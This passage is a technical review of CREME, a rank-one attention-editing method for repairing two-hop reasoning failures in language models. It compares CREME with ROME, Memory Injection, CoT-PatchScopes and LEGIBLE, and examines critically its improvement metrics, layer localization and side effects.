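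The change to each matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers determine the change to all 16.8 million weights in the matrix. ROME's edits also have rank one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layers.

### What the user has to supply

The user supplies the two-hop prompt, the second-hop prompt and the layers to edit. CREME's formula does not contain the final answer, but the user has to know the bridge entity, Poe, because the second-hop prompt names it. Biran and colleagues raise this as a drawback and add that editing a model's weights can disrupt the model in other ways. Their method, back-patching, needs neither the bridge entity nor a change to the weights, but choosing the right pair of layers is a problem.

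The objection limits where CREME is useful, but software could probably meet the requirement in many cases. In a composition failure, the model by definition answers the first-hop question correctly. A program that can split the question could therefore query the model for Dupin's creator and use the reply to write the second-hop prompt. It could also detect the failure by comparing the model's two answers, France for Dupin's creator and the United States for Poe. Li and colleagues hope that models will eventually correct themselves, which would require something like this. But in their experiments, they took ready-made prompts from MQuAKE and used the correct answers to find the failures.

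Leaving out the final answer is also less of a restriction than it appears. CREME applies to cases where the model answers the second-hop question correctly, so anyone who has that question can give it to the model and read the answer. Finding out the nationality of Dupin's creator therefore doesn't require an edit. The edit is worth making because it might also correct the model's answers to other questions.

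### Three other ways to repair the answer

Li and colleagues compare CREME with ROME and with two methods specific to two-hop failures. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced the first in *Memory Injections*, and Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the second, CoT-PatchScopes, in *Patchscopes*. The methods differ in what they change and in what the user must know to use them.

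| Method | What it changes | Duration | Needs the bridge? | Needs the correct answer? | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREME | $W_O$ in six layers | Permanent | Yes | No | Layers |
| Memory Injection | An attention module's output | One run | Yes | No | Layer and strength |
| CoT-PatchScopes | A hidden state | One run | No | No | Where to split the prompt, two layers |
| ROME | One MLP matrix | Permanent | No | Yes | Subject phrase and layer |

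Memory Injection adds the name of the bridge to the model's internal state while the model is running. It marks the tokens of the name in a vector $B$, with a 1 for each of them and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. It then converts $B$ into a hidden-state vector with the transpose of $W_u$, the matrix that normally turns hidden states into token scores, and adds the result to the attention output $a_l$:

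$$a_l \leftarrow a_l + \tau\,B\,W_u^T$$

The user chooses the layer $l$ and the strength $\tau$. In one example, Sakarvadia and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a prompt about where the world's largest coral reef system lies. Injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. They prefer a temporary change because editing the weights may hard-code a link between distant facts and damage other knowledge.

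The injected vector depends only on the name and is the same in every layer. CREME takes $v_*$ from an actual run at the layer it edits, so $v_*$ is in a form that later layers normally receive. Li and colleagues suggest that CREME does better because of this compatibility.

Their version of Memory Injection may not have been tuned as well as it could be, though. They tried injection strengths from 1 to 10, not up to 15 as Sakarvadia and colleagues did, and chose 10 for OpenAlpaca-3B. They also chose to inject at that model's last layer, 26, so any gain from this setting is unlikely to come from a repaired second hop.

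CoT-PatchScopes imitates written chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning by moving a hidden state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the prompt "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They take the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which should represent Microsoft, and insert it at the word "of". They also block attention between the two parts of the prompt. The model then continues as if it had been asked about Microsoft's current CEO, although the word "Microsoft" never appears in the prompt.

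This requires knowing where the first hop begins and which layers to use. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and described the method as a proof of concept. Li and colleagues applied one fixed pair to all questions, which is a harder test. For LLaMA-2-7B, they chose the pair that most increased the probability of the correct answers, which moved the state from layer 12 to layer 4. *Auto-Patching* (2025) tries to remove the manual work by training classifiers to decide which hidden states to patch.

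ROME uses the same update formula as CREME, but it edits an MLP and takes its key from the last token of the subject. To get the value, it uses up to 20 steps of gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model produce a chosen answer, whereas CREME records $v_*$ from a second run. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model generally describes the subject.

To apply ROME to two-hop questions, Li and colleagues treated the whole first-hop phrase as the subject and edited layer 5. In the Dupin case, ROME would attach the answer "United States" to "the creator of C. Auguste Dupin" as if it were a single fact. This edit doesn't require the model to retrieve Poe, so there is little reason to expect it to help with a question about where Dupin's creator died.

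## How far the repair carries over

Li and colleagues tested each edit on four kinds of prompt to see whether it also corrects the answers to other questions. One example concerns Lou Pearlman, an American music manager. When asked for the capital of his country, the model answered "United States of America", which is the bridge entity. The table shows the tests for this case.

| Test | What the prompt asks for | Average prompts per edit | Answer measured |
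|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Capital of Pearlman's country | 1 | Washington, D.C. |
| Paraphrases | The same, in other words | 3.4 | Washington, D.C. |
| Same first hop | Official language of Pearlman's country | 2.6 | American English |
| Unrelated | Continent of the singer Emma Bunton's country | 9.5 | Washington, D.C. |

A good repair raises the probability of the answer everywhere except on the unrelated questions, where "Washington, D.C." would be wrong.

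### The main scores

The main score is the improvement percentage, the relative change in an answer's probability $p$ after the edit:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

A score of +1.0 means the probability doubled. If an answer has several tokens, $p$ is the mean of their probabilities, as with the logit lens.

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Same first hop | Unrelated (lower is better) |
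|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | CREME | +17.0 | +7.99 | +1.27 | +0.86 |
| | Memory Injection | +2.21 | +0.30 | +0.32 | +26.72 |
| | CoT-PatchScopes | +1.20 | – | – | – |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | CREME | +43.3 | +23.71 | +3.61 | +1.24 |
| | Memory Injection | +0.98 | +0.45 | +0.75 | +2.93 |
| | CoT-PatchScopes | +0.91 | – | – | – |

CREME did best on every test. CoT-PatchScopes has only one score per model because it works on a single input.

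Li and colleagues compared CREME with ROME only on OpenAlpaca-3B. ROME, which needs the correct answer as an input, made that answer more probable than the model's original wrong one on 98.0% of the edited prompts, compared with 95.3% for CREME. On paraphrases, CREME did better (70.5% against 62.5%). CREME also had better improvement percentages on questions with the same first hop (+3.61 against +1.24), where higher is better, and on unrelated questions (+1.24 against +5.37), where lower is better.

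### Why the averages mislead

An average of ratios can be large when very little has changed. Suppose an edit raises the correct answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.05 on one prompt and leaves it at 0.5 on another. The relative improvements are +49 and 0, which average +24.5. But the mean probability rises only from 0.2505 to 0.275, and the model will still almost always get the improved prompt wrong.

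CREME's +17.0 could therefore reflect solid gains on most prompts or very large ratios on a few where the correct answer's probability started near zero. Li and colleagues warn against multiplying these scores by the average starting probability. Doing so for OpenAlpaca-3B would give a probability of 319%, so the largest ratios must come from prompts with very low starting values.

Li and colleagues took the measure from Sakarvadia and colleagues, whose own results also show a larger percentage gain where the starting probability is lower. With GPT-2 Small, Memory Injection raised the probability of the correct answer by 45% on handwritten prompts, where it started at an average of 0.087, and by 424% on automatically generated ones, where it started at 0.00086. A 424% rise from 0.00086 reaches only about 0.0045, while a 45% rise from 0.087 reaches 0.126. Sakarvadia and colleagues did at least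 leave out values more than two standard deviations from the mean, which Li and colleagues do not mention doing.

The same caution applies to Memory Injection's poor score of +26.72 on unrelated questions. The measured answer started at an average probability of 0.3% on those questions, so a few extreme ratios may account for much of the score.

### What the edited model answers

Li and colleagues also give figures that are easier to interpret. These are for LLaMA-2-7B.

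| Measure | Before | After CREME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more probable than the original wrong one, edited prompt | 59.5% | 87.5% |
| The same, paraphrases | 35.7% | 52.9% |
| Accuracy, paraphrases | 6.3% | 18.3% |
| Accuracy, same first hop | 29.9% | 38.3% |

Li and colleagues selected composition failures using questions, but edited the fill-in versions of those questions. On 59.5% of the fill-in prompts, the model already preferred the correct answer to the wrong one it had given to the question. It could still have answered incorrectly, since a third answer might have been more likely than either. The correct answers had an average probability of only 3.2% on these prompts.

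Before editing, the wrong answer was ahead of the correct one on 40.5% of the edited prompts. CREME reversed the order in about 69% of those cases, after subtracting any that got worse, but in only 27% of the equivalent cases on paraphrases. Memory Injection barely changed the order, with the correct answer ahead on 63.0% of the edited prompts and 40.3% of the paraphrases. CoT-PatchScopes lowered the share for edited prompts to 53.0%.

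CREME left the probability of the original wrong answer roughly unchanged, so it works by making the correct answer more probable than the wrong one, which remains likely. This may be one reason the correct answer is more probable than the original wrong one on 52.9% of paraphrases after the repair, but the model answers only 18.3% of them correctly. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy on the edited prompt itself.

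The CREME paper also does not report how many failures were edited, but the percentages for the edited prompts all correspond to whole numbers out of 200 for LLaMA-2-7B and out of 150 for OpenAlpaca-3B. If those are the totals, LLaMA-2-7B had about 530 questions with the same first hop, and the rise from 29.9% to 38.3% represents about 45 more correct answers, a modest gain that is probably not just noise.

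### Does the edit restore the bridge?

Questions with the same first hop as the edited one give the best evidence that the repair carries over. If the edit makes the United States available as the bridge, the model should get better at naming both the capital and the official language of Pearlman's country. Pushing "Washington, D.C." into every prompt about Pearlman would not help it name the language.

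Two published examples fit this reading. After the edit for the nationality of C. Auguste Dupin's creator, the model also changed its answer for the city where that creator died from Paris to Baltimore, which is correct for Edgar Allan Poe. An edit for the capital of the country of Sven Väth, a German DJ, changed the answer about the official language from "Germany" to "German". The model did not repeat the edited answer in either case. Baltimore is the stronger evidence, because an edit that only made the model favour American cities would more likely produce New York.

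But these are selected examples, and the averages could also arise because the edit raises the probability of many words associated with the same country or person. In that case, "American English" would become more probable after the Pearlman edit even if the model still did not connect Pearlman with the United States.

ROME's score gives a rough idea of how large the effect of association could be. ROME stores the final answer but not the bridge, yet it scored +1.24 on questions with the same first hop. CREME scored +3.61, almost three times as high, which suggests that association does not explain all of its gain, although averages of ratios are a poor basis for this comparison.

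Asking for the official language of Emma Bunton's country after the Pearlman edit could separate the two readings, because Bunton is British. If "American English" became more probable for her too, the edit would be making American words more probable in general, whereas a rise only for Pearlman would suggest that the model had a better link from him to his country. The test on unrelated questions can't distinguish between these because it tracks only the edited answer, "Washington, D.C."

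### What the best layer proves

Li and colleagues repeated the edit at layers 5, 10, 19, 23 and 29. It worked far better at layer 19 than at the others, and they present this as agreeing with the module swap, whose effect also peaked there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating a fact in a model barely helped predict how well an edit would work, which is a reason for caution. They located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a prompt and measures how far restoring part of the original run recovers the correct answer. They then used ROME to change the same facts at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly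 negative ($-0.13$).

This doesn't contradict the result for layer 19, because Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. But they couldn't infer where an edit would work from where a fact appeared to be stored. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others. However, their experiments edited MLPs to change single facts, while CREME edits attention to repair a two-step process.

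CREME's layer comparison is weak evidence that the original fault was at layer 19. CREME makes the module swap permanent, so an edit should help most at the layer where the swap helped most, whatever the output contains. Success at layer 19 shows only that the edit reproduces the swap.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that this kind of agreement can be misleading. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit, computed from the same activations used to select the heads, worked much better at those heads than at random ones. When they optimised the edit through training, random heads often did just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits matched the effect of training across the whole model. An edit optimised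 for layer 10 might likewise close some of the gap to layer 19.

### Side effects

The test on unrelated questions checks whether the edited answer wrongly appears in response to them. It doesn't check whether the model still answers those questions correctly or writes fluently. The code from Zhaoyi-Li21 resamples the unrelated questions because some in the original file had the same answer as the edited prompt.

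The test is also easy in the Pearlman example. The correct answers to the unrelated prompts are a continent and a language, so even a damaged model would be unlikely to answer with a capital city. A prompt about the capital of Emma Bunton's country would be harder, because it resembles the edited prompt and so probably has a similar key.

Other editing methods do the most damage to other facts about the edited subject. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ROME and MEMIT, a related method that spreads an edit over several layers, by changing one fact about a subject and then asking about a different one. On three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, MEMIT made the inserted answer more probable than the correct one in 70–75% of cases, and ROME in 51–67%, compared with 2–6% before editing. For questions about other subjects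 with the same relation, the rate after editing was 15–21%, only slightly higher than before. Li and colleagues do not report this measure for CREME. It would show how often edits cause errors like "Washington, D.C." displacing "American English" in the question about Pearlman's language.

Editing several layers can add to the damage. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to write the same fact into one to six layers of GPT-J. Editing six layers instead of one raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But on a separate test of nearby facts, the share of cases in which the model still ranked the original answer higher fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. A fluency score, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 621 to 290.

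The gain came entirely from questions that used the new fact as the second hop. When the new fact was the first hop, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The inserted first-hop answer often blocked the final one, much as a strong "France" can block "Macron".

CREME's main experiments also edit six layers, but they edit attention modules and do not force a chosen answer in each layer, so the damage may well be smaller. Li and colleagues report no fluency scores or accuracy on neighbouring facts that could confirm this. They also report no test of many repairs in the same model, which matters because He and colleagues cite earlier work in which many ROME and MEMIT edits made models forget other knowledge.

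A finding by He and colleagues may also help explain why paraphrases benefit less. They compared ROME's keys for original and reworded prompts and found that cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Edits in deeper layers also carried over less well to new wordings. If attention keys behave the same way, many paraphrases will receive only part of the correction from an edit around layer 19.

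### A later test of the same idea

CREME appears to have no published independent rerun, although a search by title could miss one inside a larger comparison. The closest later test is in Shi (2026), *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, which cites CREME but does not run it. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, also tries to repair two-hop answers by correcting the bridge.

To find out where the model needs the bridge, Shi put a first-hop phrase such as "the author of *Misery*" into a second-hop prompt and replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase with one from the neutral sentence "This is about Stephen King". In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this helped most at layers 2–10 and hardly at all in late layers. Shi concludes that the second hop starts to use the bridge in the middle layers and can't use one that arrives later.

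A second experiment blocked attention to the bridge phrase from a given layer onward. In Llama 3 8B, blocking it from layer 18 left 95% of the correct answers intact. This is relevant to CREME because LLaMA-2-7B has the same number of layers, and the swap worked best at layers 18 and 19. If the two models are alike, the necessary information from the phrase has usually reached the last token by then, which adds to the doubt about whether the swap delivers the bridge.

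LEGIBLE trains small additions to the weights so that the hidden state at the end of a first-hop phrase matches the one from the neutral sentence. Another training term keeps the states for a few other subjects of the same relation unchanged. The neutral sentence does not prompt the model for the nationality, so the target is much less likely to contain the final answer than CREME's value, which comes from a run in which the model is already producing that answer.

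Most of Shi's experiments insert new facts, but one applies LEGIBLE to facts that Qwen2.5-7B should already know. Shi rewrote the first-hop fact of 213 chains without adding information, then tested two-hop questions that kept the bridge but used a second relation absent from training. This test resembles CREME's test with the same first hop, except that Shi counted only questions where the model knew both single facts.

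| Accuracy on two-hop questions | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 203 questions | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| The 50 questions the original model got wrong | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text made the model worse, so extra exposure to the fact does not explain the gain. Shi tested for shortcuts by swapping the starting name for one with a different bridge entity. The original model still gave the old answer to 7.9% of the questions, and with these excluded, accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Accuracy on other facts with the same relation fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86.

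These results support CREME's aim more strongly than CREME's own scores do. They show that correcting the bridge can repair a whole group of questions, including relations that training did not cover. They do not support CREME's choice of token position, because LEGIBLE corrects the phrase that describes the bridge, while CREME takes its key and value from the last token. This experiment covers only one model.

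LEGIBLE's side effects were larger when Shi inserted new facts. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B retained 66% of the neighbouring facts it had recalled before and 92% of the unrelated ones. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 46% and 79%.

### Models that write out the steps

A repair of this kind matters less when the model can write before it answers. Ye and colleagues asked edited models two-hop questions in an ordinary chat, without telling them how to answer, and had an AI judge rate how well each reply agreed with the inserted fact. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 6.4 out of 100 before ROME edits to 65.8 after them, though the same edits did poorly on the usual tests of direct answers.

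The edited model named the bridge entity before the final answer in 81.3% of its correct replies, compared with 75% for the unedited model. A few correct replies gave the final answer first and explained it afterwards, and the rest gave only the answer.
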